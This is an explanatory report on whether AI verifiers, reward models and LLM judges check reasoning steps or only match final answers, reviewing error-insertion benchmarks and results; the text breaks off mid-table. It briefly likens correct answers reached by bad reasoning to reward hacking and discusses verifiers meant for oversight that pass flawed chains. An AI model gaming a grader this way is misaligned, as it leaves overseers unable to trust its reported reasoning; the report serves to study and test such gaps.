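# Testing whether AI verifiers check reasoning steps or only match answers

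## Why a correct verdict does not show that the steps were checked

Large language models solve hard problems by writing out their steps, and a second model often judges the result. In this report, a chain is the written solution, including its steps and final answer, and a verifier is any model that judges a chain it did not write. Engineers use verifiers to pick the best of many sampled solutions and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Researchers have also proposed using them for oversight, to check another model's reasoning for signs of trouble.

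People who rely on a verifier usually want its verdict to rest on the reasoning, but a verifier can also reach the right verdict by judging only whether the final answer looks right. Most of the time this gives the same result as checking the steps, because bad reasoning tends to end in a wrong answer. An ordinary accuracy score counts right verdicts, so it doesn't show which method the verifier used. Researchers have therefore built tests in which the two methods give different results. They insert errors into valid solutions, pair flawed reasoning with correct answers or sound reasoning with wrong ones, and withhold or falsify the answer.

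People worry most about chains that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, compare this to reward hacking, in which a model earns its score in a way its designers did not want. Because the conclusion is correct, a verifier that checks only conclusions will pass every such chain.

### Kinds of verifier

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) formally defines a verifier as a function that takes a question and a reasoning chain and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the chain's correctness. The main kinds of verifier differ in how they arrive at that number.

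An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on labels that record only whether the final answer was right. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled many solutions to each problem, checked the final answers automatically, and trained a model to predict the result. They used the prediction at the last token as the score for the whole solution. Their model receives the whole chain and could in principle use the steps, so when Xiao and Zhu (2026) write in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that an ORM evaluates only the final answer, they describe the label better than the input. But the labels do little to encourage the use of the steps, and a solution that reaches the correct answer by incorrect reasoning is marked correct in the training data. Lightman and colleagues call these solutions false positives.

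A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and the labels usually come from people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled every step before it correct and all steps from that point on incorrect. Human labels are expensive, so some developers estimate a step's label by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer, which makes the label depend on the final answer again.

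An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade a chain of reasoning or find its errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 off-the-shelf models this way, each of which wrote some reasoning and then a boxed "correct" or "incorrect". Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, can also be judges. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had nine of them grade solutions to mathematics problems on a scale from 0 to 3. Reasoning models can write much more before giving a grade, and can use that reasoning to solve the problem themselves.

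These categories overlap. The same generative model can be used in several ways, as in *ScalePRM* (2025). Its outcome version outputs a single yes or no, its process version outputs a verdict for every step and then a final one, and a third version writes a rationale before each step verdict. Formal checkers, such as proof systems and code execution, differ somewhat because they follow fixed rules that anyone can inspect, so nobody has to infer their method from their verdicts.

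Neither a neural verifier's training labels nor its prompt establishes whether it checks the steps, so researchers have to infer this from other evidence. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that their outcome-trained reward models agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels they had learned from. The grading prompt for reasoning models in *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) instructs the model to verify all calculations and examine the logical flow between steps, but then requests the verdict in the form "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", which a model could answer correctly without doing any of those checks.

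### Three routes to a verdict

Step checking means testing whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Given a problem x and a chain of steps τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_L, the verifier h runs on every prefix of the chain. It outputs YES on (τ₁, …, τ_ℓ) if τ_ℓ is a valid inference from x and the earlier steps, assuming those earlier steps are correct, and NO otherwise. The verifier accepts the chain if it outputs YES on every prefix. Otherwise it rejects the chain and reports the smallest ℓ for which it output NO. Identifying that step is called localization, and it is harder than detecting that the chain contains an error.

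Papers differ on how a verifier should treat the steps after the first error. Balcan and colleagues let the verifier output anything there. The annotation rules in *Hard2Verify* (2025) count a later step as incorrect if it relies on a wrong one, even when its own computation is right. The verifier in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) judges each step by whether it can be derived from the problem and the preceding steps. All of them put the first error in the same place. According to Lightman and colleagues, judging a solution without an easily checked final answer amounts to finding its first mistake.

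Answer matching is much simpler than checking steps. The verifier compares the chain's last line with a reference answer that comes from outside the chain. Yeadon and colleagues define a bare version, a conclusion-only oracle, which reads no steps and flags a chain exactly when its final answer disagrees with the certified one. Labelled benchmarks come with an answer key, so it is easy to give a verifier everything it needs to match answers without intending to test answer matching.

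Even without an answer key, a capable model can judge a solution by its final answer, because it can solve the problem itself and compare results. Sun and colleagues call this "Independent Solving" and contrast it with "Step Tracing", which goes through the solution line by line. Some systems are designed to have the verifier re-solve the problem. The verifier prompt in *ODSA* (2026) includes the problem, a proposed final answer "with no supporting work", and instructions to try to refute the answer and to solve the problem independently before accepting it. This is a sensible way to check answers, but it provides no evidence about steps because the model never receives any.

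Re-solving works best on problems the verifier finds easy, which for current models include much of mathematics. Each of the nine models in Sun and colleagues' study solved at least 94.7% of the test problems when asked to. When the verifier's own solution is wrong, re-solving leads to recognizable errors, in which the verifier rejects correct chains and accepts any chain that makes the same mistake. This may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found that stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by closely related models.

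Sun and colleagues sorted verifiers' explanations by route, but they warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its verdict. The alternative to reading explanations is to change the reasoning chain in a controlled way and see whether the verdict changes.

### Four combinations of reasoning and answer

A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and removes 20 pens. Are more than 70 left?

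| Combination | Steps | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and correct | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 20 = 76 | Yes |
| Flawed and correct | 12 × 8 = 98; 98 − 20 = 78 | Yes |
| Flawed and wrong | 12 × 8 = 86; 86 − 20 = 66 | No |
| Sound steps, wrong answer | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 20 = 76 | No |

A chain counts as sound if it has no invalid step before its stated answer, and as flawed if it has at least one. If a chain is sound and its answer is correct, or it is flawed and its answer is wrong, checking the steps and matching the answer give the same verdict. These two kinds of chain therefore can't show which method a verifier used, however many of them a benchmark contains.

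The chain with 98 in it distinguishes a step checker, which rejects it at the multiplication, from an answer matcher, which accepts it because its final "yes" matches the correct answer. Bad arithmetic can easily lead to the right answer on this question, since any product above 90 leaves more than 70 pens. Mistakes are less likely to produce a correct numerical answer, but it happens. Xiao and Zhu give a toy case with the equation 2x + 4 = 10, in which a model says that x must be half of 10, which is 5, then subtracts 2 for no good reason and gets the correct solution, x = 3.

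The chain with sound steps and a wrong answer contradicts itself in its last line, because 76 is more than 70 but its answer is "no". *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023) classifies good reasoning that doesn't connect with a wrong final prediction as "incomplete reasoning". A step checker and an answer matcher should both reject this chain as a whole. They differ in where they place the fault, because a step checker would accept both 96 and 76.

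Studies differ on what counts as flawed reasoning. Sun and colleagues treat the removal of an essential step as a flaw, while Yeadon and colleagues do not label a claim false merely because its justification is incomplete. Suppose the pen chain ran "12 × 8 = 96, so yes, more than 70 are left", with no subtraction. A verifier that accepted it would be wrong under the rule of Sun and colleagues but probably right under that of Yeadon and colleagues.

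Combining a PRM's step scores into one verdict on the chain can also hide an error that the PRM found. Suppose a PRM catches the error in the 98 chain and scores its three lines 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95 (invented numbers). Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives about 0.05. Xiao and Zhu describe taking the minimum, which is also 0.05, or the average, which is 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, averaging would accept the chain even though the PRM caught the bad step. Accepting a flawed chain therefore does not by itself prove that the verifier was matching answers.

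### How an answer matcher earns a high score

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 reasoning chains. Of these, 500 have sound steps and a correct answer, 450 have flawed steps and a wrong answer, and 50 have flawed steps and a correct answer. A verifier that only compares final answers with a correct answer key accepts the 550 chains with correct answers and rejects the other 450. Its verdict is right for 950 chains, an accuracy of 95%, and it rejects 90% of the flawed chains without checking any steps.

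A verifier that does check steps, but imperfectly, and judges 93% of the chains correctly in every group would have lower accuracy than the answer matcher. If the benchmark instead contained 250 flawed chains with wrong answers and 250 flawed chains with correct answers, the answer matcher would drop to 75% and the step checker would stay at 93%. The ranking changes with the mix of chains in the benchmark, even though both verifiers stay the same.

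Let p be the share of flawed chains that end in the correct answer. If the answer key is correct and every sound chain ends in the correct answer, an answer matcher accepts every sound chain and rejects a share 1 − p of the flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is therefore 1 − p/2. In the invented benchmark, p is 0.1, so the balanced accuracy is 0.95.

Real data can look much like this. Of the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 130 have sound reasoning and correct answers, 83 have wrong answers, and 24 have correct answers but flawed reasoning. So p is 24/107, or about 0.22, and the formula gives 0.888. Their conclusion-only oracle got the same score while catching none of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

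Some evaluations define a correct solution as one with the correct final answer. On most of Lu and colleagues' tasks, a solution counts as correct when its boxed answer matches the known one. Under this definition, an answer matcher would score 100% on the first invented benchmark. A perfect step checker would score 95%, because its 50 rejections of flawed chains with correct answers would count as mistakes. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a verifier helps to select right answers, which is what Lu and colleagues wanted to know. But it penalizes step checking, so it should not be treated as a measure of it.

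### The chain effect and the answer effect

A better measurement compares verdicts across the four combinations. Write V(chain, answer) for the share of chains of a given type that a verifier accepts, so that V(flawed, correct) is the share of flawed chains with correct answers that get through. Two differences matter:

Chain effect = V(sound, correct) − V(flawed, correct)

Answer effect = V(sound, correct) − V(sound, wrong)

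The chain effect is the fall in acceptance when a flawed chain replaces a sound one and the answer stays the same. The answer effect is the fall in acceptance when a wrong answer replaces the correct one and the reasoning stays the same. One can also measure the answer effect on flawed reasoning, as V(flawed, correct) − V(flawed, wrong), provided the steps are identical. The two flawed pen chains don't meet this condition, because one contains 98 and the other 86. The right comparison for "98, 78, yes" is "98, 78, no".

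The values below are for a verifier that follows one route perfectly. The step checker has two columns because its verdict may cover only the steps before the stated answer or the last line as well.

| | Step checker, earlier steps only | Step checker, whole chain | Answer matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(sound, correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V(flawed, correct) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| V(flawed, wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
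| V(sound, wrong) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain effect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer effect, sound steps | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer effect, flawed steps | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A re-solver that compares only final answers belongs in the last column, so long as it solves the problem correctly.

The chain effect distinguishes step checking from answer matching, but the answer effect on sound steps does not if the experimenter has only one verdict on the whole chain. A perfect step checker rejects "96, 76, no" because "no" does not follow from 76, and an answer matcher rejects it because the key says "yes", so both show an answer effect of 1. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs either a separate verdict on the earlier steps or the same comparison on flawed steps, where a step checker rejects both chains and an answer matcher changes its verdict. Separate verdicts may be worth having anyway. *Solving Inequality Proofs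 with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one judge for the final answer and four others for different kinds of step error, after a single judge doing all of these tasks had agreed poorly with human labels.

Real verifiers fall between these extremes, where the chain effect alone can mislead. If one verifier's acceptance rate falls from 0.95 for sound chains to 0.60 for flawed ones, and another's falls from 0.40 to 0.05 (these figures are also invented), both have a chain effect of 0.35. But the first accepts most flawed chains, while the second rejects most sound ones. Reports of a chain effect should therefore include both acceptance rates.

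### What passing requires

A verifier counts as a step checker if it accepts sound reasoning, rejects flawed reasoning that has a correct answer, and judges the earlier steps the same way when only the stated answer changes.

A test of a verifier must also check that it accepts sound chains, because a verifier that rejects everything catches every error. One model that Yeadon and colleagues tested flagged 94.5% of all chains, including 97.2% of the flawed ones, and accepted only 7.8% of the sound ones. It would have ranked first by errors caught. Balcan and colleagues call accepting a bad step a soundness error and rejecting a good one a completeness error. They point out that completeness errors often do less harm in practice, because the system can ask for another attempt. That is a fair argument about deployment, but indiscriminate rejection doesn't show whether a verifier examines steps.

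An answer matcher cannot meet the condition that requires rejecting flawed chains with correct answers. The last condition detects a verifier that does examine steps but whose judgment of them is influenced by the answer. Such a verifier might correctly accept "96, 76, yes" and reject "98, 78, yes", but then report a multiplication mistake in "96, 76, no". A wrong answer is good evidence of an error somewhere, but here the error is in the last line. A verifier that marks 12 × 8 = 96 as wrong has inferred an error from the answer and then attributed it to a correct step.

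A re-solver can still imitate a step checker by comparing its own intermediate figures with those in the chain. It would calculate 96, see 98 in the flawed chain, and reject the chain without testing any inference. A sound chain that uses a different method exposes this. For example, twenty pens are two full boxes and four more pens, so the shop has ten boxes less four pens, which is 80 − 4 = 76, and the answer is yes. The figure 96 does not appear in that solution, so a verifier that only compares figures may well reject it. The sound chains in a test should include some like this.

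## Inserting an error into a valid solution

A test that separates step checking from answer matching needs reasoning chains with an error at a known step. Models make many errors on their own, but these vary in kind and position and come without an error-free version of the same chain. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of human readers, used inserted errors because natural ones are hard to control. A person confirmed the single intended error in each of its 42 altered chains.

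### The procedure

1. Take a chain whose steps someone has verified. A correct final answer isn't enough, because a chain can reach it by bad reasoning and would then contain a second error that nobody planned.
2. Choose the step to change. A verifier could find an error in the first or last step by looking only there, so the middle of the chain is a safer place.
3. Choose the type of error, such as a wrong number, a misused rule or a missing premise.
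4. Edit the step. A program can swap one number for another, or a language model can rewrite the step.
5. Decide whether to propagate the error. A propagated error carries its consequences through all later steps, while an unpropagated error leaves those steps as they were.
6. Confirm that the edited step no longer follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Changing "12 × 8 = 96" to "12 × 8 is more than 90" alters the line but keeps it true, so that edit fails.
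7. Pair the result with the original and have the verifier judge both. The problem and the earlier steps are the same in the two chains, so apart from random variation in the verifier's output, any difference in the verdict comes from the edit.

If the stated answer also stays the same, the pair measures the chain effect.

How often a verifier detects an inserted error depends on the type of error and the prompt. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), model verifiers had more trouble detecting omissions than contradictions or invented facts. They caught 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt based on a taxonomy of errors, and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean chains in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the verifiers then wrongly flagged half of the clean chains. A low score on one type of error under one prompt is therefore weak evidence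 about a verifier in general.

### Three errors in the pen chain

The valid solution to the pen problem multiplies 12 by 8 to get 96, subtracts 20 to get 76, and answers "yes", more than 70 pens are left. Here are three ways to insert an error into its first line.

| Edit | Steps | Stated answer | Clue besides the false product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpropagated | 12 × 8 = 98; 96 − 20 = 76 | Yes | 98 turns into 96 |
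| Propagated, answer changes | 12 × 8 = 86; 86 − 20 = 66 | No | The answer is wrong |
| Propagated, answer stays | 12 × 8 = 98; 98 − 20 = 78 | Yes | None |

If an edit changes 12 × 8 = 96 to 12 × 8 = 98 but leaves the later lines alone, the product is wrong and the next line still starts from 96. A verifier can detect that mismatch without computing 12 × 8, so a rejection shows that it read the steps but doesn't show that it checked the multiplication.

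Changing 96 to 86 and updating the later lines to match keeps the numbers consistent with each other but changes the answer from "yes" to "no". A verifier that solves the problem itself gets "yes" and can reject the solution without reading its steps.

Changing 96 to 98 and carrying the change through leaves neighbouring lines consistent and the final answer correct. Of the three edits, only this one defeats both a verifier that compares neighbouring lines and one that compares answers. A verifier that solves the problem itself could still notice that its own product was 96. Chains like this are harder to make because the experimenter has to find an error that invalidates the reasoning without changing the answer. Sun and colleagues built their VAIR (valid answer, invalid reasoning) dataset from such chains.

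### Whether verifiers notice the clash

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found that even an unpropagated error can be hard to catch. They audited CoT-Pass@k, a metric that counts a solution as a success only if its answer is correct and an LLM judge approves its reasoning. They took 720 correctly answered solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. In each one, a program picked a number located between 40% and 70% of the way through and replaced it with a near miss, for example by transposing two digits. The rest of the solution, including the final answer, was unchanged.

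Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the untouched solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the edited ones. The acceptance rate was about the same for two judges and about two points higher on the edited solutions for the third, a difference small enough to be noise.

Some of these misses may be excusable. The solutions came from reasoning models with budgets of up to 65,536 tokens, and a number picked at random from that much reasoning may matter little to the argument. A judge might also treat the altered number as a typo. It is much harder to excuse that the same judges' assessments barely changed when the program deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and reattached the final answer.

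Taşaltı and colleagues also come closer than other work to comparing propagated and unpropagated errors. In another version of each solution, the program replaced every occurrence of the correct final value with the same wrong number, so that the chain supported its wrong answer. Two of the three judges accepted these solutions more readily than solutions in which only the stated answer was wrong. Removing the contradiction between a bad chain and its answer therefore seems to make the chain more acceptable. This is only a rough form of propagation, because the program swapped one value and recalculated nothing. The study also has no chain with a propagated error and a correct answer. A direct comparison would use two versions of the same chain, with the same error and the same final answer, and propagate the error in only one of them.

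Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that when an error propagates, a verifier working forwards may accept the step that introduces it and reject a later step, where its consequences become visible. Their method therefore checks both whether each step follows from what came before and whether it supports what comes next.

The second question helps in the unpropagated pen chain, since a total of 98 pens gives no basis for "96 − 20". When the chain carries 98 through, the first line supports the second, so the question does little to help a verifier that has missed the false product.

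Asking a verifier where the error is can also show which clue it used. If it names the second line of the unpropagated chain, it has probably noticed the clash without checking the product. Locating the error is hard for current judges. According to Taşaltı and colleagues, Mittal and Arike (2026) inserted errors into human-labelled mathematics solutions and found that judges detected that a chain was wrong far more reliably than they located the error.

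### PRMBench

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) is the larger of two benchmarks that apply the insertion procedure to PRMs, with 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Song, Su and colleagues took fully correct solutions from PRM800K, a human-labelled set released by Lightman and colleagues, and asked GPT-4o to introduce an error of a given type and list the erroneous steps. The eight error types include false statements, contradictions between steps and missing conditions. A ninth category contains 165 sound chains that solve a problem by different routes. The average chain has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are erroneous. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the data and judged over 92% of the edits correct and reasonable, so a few percent of the edits may not have worked as intended.

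The instructions to GPT-4o called for plausible but incorrect reasoning and didn't specify whether the final answer should change, so some inserted errors affect the answer and others don't. In one published example, the edited solution to a trigonometry problem uses a formula for the sum of two sines where it needs one for their product, then abandons that formula and arrives at the correct value, 1/8. In another, a currency conversion reaches the correct $1,250, then changes it to $12,500 as if correcting a mistake. Song and colleagues report scores by type of error, so the scores don't show how often a wrong answer revealed the error.

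The benchmark's labels can also mark true statements as erroneous. In the trigonometry example, the formula for the sum of sines is true, and so are the first lines that apply it. The first false equation comes four steps after the first step labeled erroneous, so a verifier loses marks for accepting the true formula.

In about a quarter of PRMBench's chains, the error is redundancy or circular reasoning, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps don't affect correctness. A verifier that checks only whether each step follows should accept them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM built on a mathematical language model, caught 3.5% of the labelled steps in the redundancy category and 43.3% in the category of false statements. Overall PRMBench scores combine the quite different skills of detecting redundancy and detecting false statements.

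GPT-4o could also change the question. In one example it changed |x − 3| = 5 to (√(x − 3))² = 5, which only x = 8 satisfies, but the chain still gave 8 and −2. This tests whether a verifier notices a missing condition, but the original and altered chains now answer different problems, so comparing them doesn't isolate a change in the reasoning.

Even with these reservations, the results show a clear bias towards accepting steps. ReasonEval-7B judged 95.5% of correct steps correctly but only 21.2% of erroneous ones, and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B judged 95.0% and 13.0% correctly. Proprietary LLM judges had a weaker bias, with GPT-4o scoring 82.9% and 58.2%. But the openly released LLMs averaged 90.3% and 24.2% as judges, a stronger bias than that of the PRMs, which averaged 82.4% and 35.5%. On the benchmark's main score, which combines performance on correct and erroneous steps, the best models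 reached 68.8 and human volunteers 83.8.

Song and colleagues also measured how similarly a model performs on fully correct chains and on edited ones. For each solution they took the model's average step accuracy, A, and defined

Similarity = 100 − |A(correct chain) − A(edited chain)|

RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scored 95.0 and ReasonEval-7B 91.6, against 79.4 for random guessing. The paper interprets high scores as a sign that a model has trouble telling good steps from bad. That is fair for these two models, because they miss most erroneous steps. But a perfect verifier would also score 100, because it would be 100% accurate on both chains, so the score means little without the separate accuracies. The chain effect avoids this problem, because a perfect verifier accepts the valid chain and rejects the one with the inserted error.

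Performance on inserted errors was also only weakly related to how well a PRM picked solutions with correct answers. Seven PRMs each chose the best of eight solutions on two mathematics benchmarks, and the rank correlation between their results and their PRMBench scores was −0.05. The correlation was 0.28 with more PRMs and four benchmarks. The seven PRMs were within 2.4 points of each other at picking solutions, so their order may be partly due to chance. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on automatically estimated step labels, had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven but was second best at picking solutions.

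### Socratic-PRMBench

*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,995 flawed chains with 20 types of error, grouped by the kind of reasoning that goes wrong, such as breaking a problem into parts or drawing a deduction. Li, Yu and colleagues kept an original chain only if its answer was correct and GPT-4o found no bad step in it. GPT-4o then inserted the error. Its instructions were much like those for PRMBench, but they also required the flawed reasoning to lead to a wrong answer.

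These chains are therefore like the pen chain with 86 in it. A verifier that re-solves the problem can detect that something is wrong before it reads the first step. That is a strong hint, but the verifier still has to work out which steps to reject, because the benchmark scores each one separately.

Gemini 2.5 Pro screened the edited chains and passed 92.7% of them. It agreed with human annotators on 93.3% of a sample. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the verifiers tested, which may have helped them a little, since the screening would tend to remove errors that Gemini could not detect.

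| Verifier | Accuracy on correct steps | Accuracy on erroneous steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8% | 42.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 22.7% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 57.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 69.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does not pass, because it flags only 42.9% of the erroneous steps. Skywork-PRM-7B flags 93.0% of them, but it also flags 77.3% of the correct steps, so its flags are weak evidence of an error. Both models still do better than random flagging, which would flag correct and erroneous steps at the same rate. Qwen flags 9.2% of the correct steps.

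The figures look worse for whole chains. Suppose a sound chain has nine steps, about the average here, and a verifier's mistakes on different steps are independent. Qwen would then accept every step in about 42% of sound chains (0.908⁹), and Skywork in about two in a million. Mistakes probably cluster in practice, which would raise both figures, but a verifier that accepts most correct steps can still reject many sound chains. Socratic-PRMBench can't measure this directly or give a chain effect because all of its chains are flawed.

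Skywork's profile may depend as much on the evaluation as on the model. A PRM outputs a score, and the evaluator must choose the cutoff below which a step is rejected. Song and colleagues report two incompatible results for Skywork-PRM-7B on PRMBench. One is 30.1% on correct steps and 79.7% on erroneous ones, and the other is 88.5% and 42.7%. They don't explain the difference, but it could come from a change in how they interpreted the scores.

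Li and colleagues also compared where the errors were with where the verifiers reported them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini tended to flag errors too late, as one would expect if they detected an error's consequences more easily than the error itself. Math-Shepherd flagged errors too early, which Li and colleagues attribute to false alarms on correct opening steps.

### Proving that the edited step does not follow

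Both benchmarks rely on a model or a volunteer to judge whether an edited step is invalid. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, prove that the step is invalid wherever they can. Their problems consist of true-or-false facts and logical rules that connect them. A program builds a chain of reasoning steps by working backwards from a target conclusion, while a symbolic prover checks that each step follows from the available premises.

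The program then picks a step and corrupts its conclusion in a way that suits the rule used in that step. It treats the false conclusion as true and recomputes every later step, so the error carries through. Finally, the prover tries to derive the corrupted conclusion from the initial facts and the steps before the edit. If it succeeds, the program discards the sample.

In one example, a rule says that exactly one of two statements, F0 and F1, is true. The chain has already established that F0 is false, so F1 must be true. The corrupted step treats the rule as if the two statements had to match and concludes that F1 is false. The prover can confirm, without anyone's judgment, that the prefix does not support that conclusion. A language model then translates both chains into English as a story about someone called London, who grew up in a foggy coastal town. Because the error is in the last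 step, it also makes the final conclusion wrong.

This kind of proof doesn't cover every error. A little over a fifth of the 20,000 training chains contain what Chi and Wang call structural errors, such as applying a rule backwards, arguing in a circle or using a fact before establishing it. The conclusion of such a step can be true, so the program checks the direction and order of the reasoning instead. In one example, the sound chain first derives that a baker called Monkey Buns makes animal-shaped pastries, then uses this to show that baking brings him joy. The flawed chain states that baking brings him joy without first deriving the fact about the pastries, and it still reaches the correct final conclusion.

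This chain is flawed but its answer is correct, so it can expose a verifier that only matches answers. However, the missing fact follows from what the chain already has, so a reader could fill the gap. Yeadon and colleagues do not count an incomplete justification as a false claim, and under that rule a verifier could reasonably accept the chain. The prover can be used to guarantee that a conclusion is underivable, but not to decide how much a chain is allowed to skip.

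Chi and Wang tested five models on 100 symbolic reasoning chains of seven to ten steps. Gemini-3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly and identified the first unsupported step in 82.5% of cases. The figures were 86.6% and 57.5% for GPT-5, and 47.9% and 16.0% for GPT-4o. The experimenter knows where the error begins in a symbolic chain, so low scores for locating it are harder to attribute to doubtful labels.

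### Whether inserted errors resemble real ones

This control limits the variety of errors. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors models make in open-ended reasoning, and a randomly changed digit is hardly typical of a capable model's mistakes. The volunteers who checked PRMBench judged whether an edited solution could plausibly occur, which is a useful filter but doesn't show that such mistakes are common.

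There is some evidence that the difference between inserted and natural errors matters. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to correct inserted errors, then compared their performance on those errors and on errors models make naturally. For Gemma and Llama models, the gap was over 40 percentage points. The study tested self-correction, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for a verifier judging another model's chain, but it is a reason not to assume that a verifier that scores well on inserted errors will catch natural ones.

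Editing can also leave traces in the wording. The edited trigonometry solution in PRMBench ends with "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x", and the currency solution contains "I must have miscalculated earlier". A verifier could learn to reject chains containing such phrases without checking any mathematics. To guard against this, Chi and Wang use the same background story and the same wording of each fact for both chains, and they instruct the translating model to avoid words such as "mistake", "invalid" and "assumes" in the text that the PRM will see. Subtler differences in style may remain, however, because the translating model still has information about which steps are erroneous.

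An experimenter can test for traces of rewriting by having the language model that inserted the errors also rewrite the correct reasoning chains without adding any. If the verifier accepts fewer of these rewritten chains than of the originals, part of its apparent success at detecting errors comes from detecting the rewriting. Using a program to replace a number avoids changes in style, but the new number usually contradicts the lines around it.

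## Flawed reasoning written to end in the correct answer

Inserting a wrong number into a solution usually makes the answer wrong too. Sun and colleagues avoided this by damaging the solution's structure instead. Solutions in their VAIR dataset may skip a step, put steps in the wrong order, or assert the answer without deriving it, but they still end in the answer from the original answer key.

### Four kinds of flaw

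Sun and colleagues started from problems with valid solutions and made four kinds of change. With the same changes, the pen problem would look like this:

| Flaw | The change | Example | Chains in VAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Remove a fact from the question and keep the solution | The question no longer gives the number of pens removed, but the chain still subtracts 20 | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | 96 − 20 = 76; 12 × 8 = 96; yes | 259 |
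| Missing step | Delete an essential step | 12 × 8 = 96; yes | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Replace the derivation with assertion | The stock must exceed 70, because a stock of this kind is one that exceeds 70; yes | 256 |

Each of these changes leaves something the chain relies on missing, out of place or stated without justification. None introduces a false calculation such as 12 × 8 = 98, so results on VAIR are weak evidence about whether a verifier catches bad arithmetic.

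VAIR's problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a collection of competition problems. Just under half came through ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark of solutions written by language models, which Sun and colleagues included to reduce the risk that models had memorized the material. This makes memorized solutions less likely, but these ProcessBench subsets draw their problems from the same two older collections, so models may well have seen the problems and their answers before.

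The study has two controls, each with 861 chains for the same 861 problems. The first uses the original sound solutions. The second uses solutions that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote with a reasoning error and a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues checked the altered chains by hand and confirmed that the solutions in the second control were wrong.

The 1,001 flawed chains came from 861 problems, so at least 721 problems appear with only one kind of flaw. Any comparison between two kinds of flaw therefore mostly uses chains from different problems. With more than 200 chains of each kind, this shouldn't matter much when the difference in results is large.

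### How nine reasoning models graded the chains

The nine models ranged from OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 to the much newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, all set to high reasoning effort. Each received a problem, a solution and instructions to grade strictly on whether the reasoning was valid, from 0 for a solution with nothing correct to 3 for a flawless one. The prompt included six graded examples. In one, a solution with its steps out of order got a 1, and in another, a solution that invented a missing premise got a 0. None of the examples omitted a step, although the rubric listed "logical leaps" as a reason for a 1.

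Sun and colleagues counted a grade of 3 as acceptance and any lower grade as rejection. A model could therefore get credit for catching a flaw when it had deducted a point for something else, such as clumsy wording. Requiring the model to locate the flaw would be a stricter test.

On the controls, all nine models accepted at least 90.5% of the sound chains and rejected at least 97.4% of the chains with wrong answers. On VAIR, o1 caught 25.2% of the flawed chains, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, caught 83.4%.

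These figures give a range for each model's chain effect. GPT-5, for example, accepted 48.4% of the flawed chains with correct answers and between 90.5% and 100% of the sound ones, so its chain effect was between 42.1 and 51.6 points. The last column below gives the difference between each model's acceptance rates for flawed chains with correct answers and flawed chains with wrong answers, calculated the same way.

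| Model | Flawed chains accepted, correct answer | Chain effect, in points | Difference between correct and wrong answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 74.8% | 15.7 to 25.2 | 72.2 to 74.8 |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% | 42.1 to 51.6 | 45.8 to 48.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% | 73.9 to 83.4 | 14.0 to 16.6 |

On these numbers, o1 looks much more like an answer matcher and Claude Fable 5 much more like a step checker. An answer matcher would have 0 and 100 in the last two columns. However, the last column doesn't isolate the effect of the answer, because the chains with wrong answers also contain different reasoning errors.

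Sun and colleagues also tested four open-weight models with a shorter prompt, which asked only for "correct" or "incorrect" and told the model to fail any solution with a logical gap, even if its answer was right. Even with this instruction, all four graded VAIR chains much less accurately than the sound controls.

### Which flaws got through

Most of the nine models detected circular reasoning. Many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly with missing ones. Three of the open-weight models followed roughly the same pattern, as their detection rates show:

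| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
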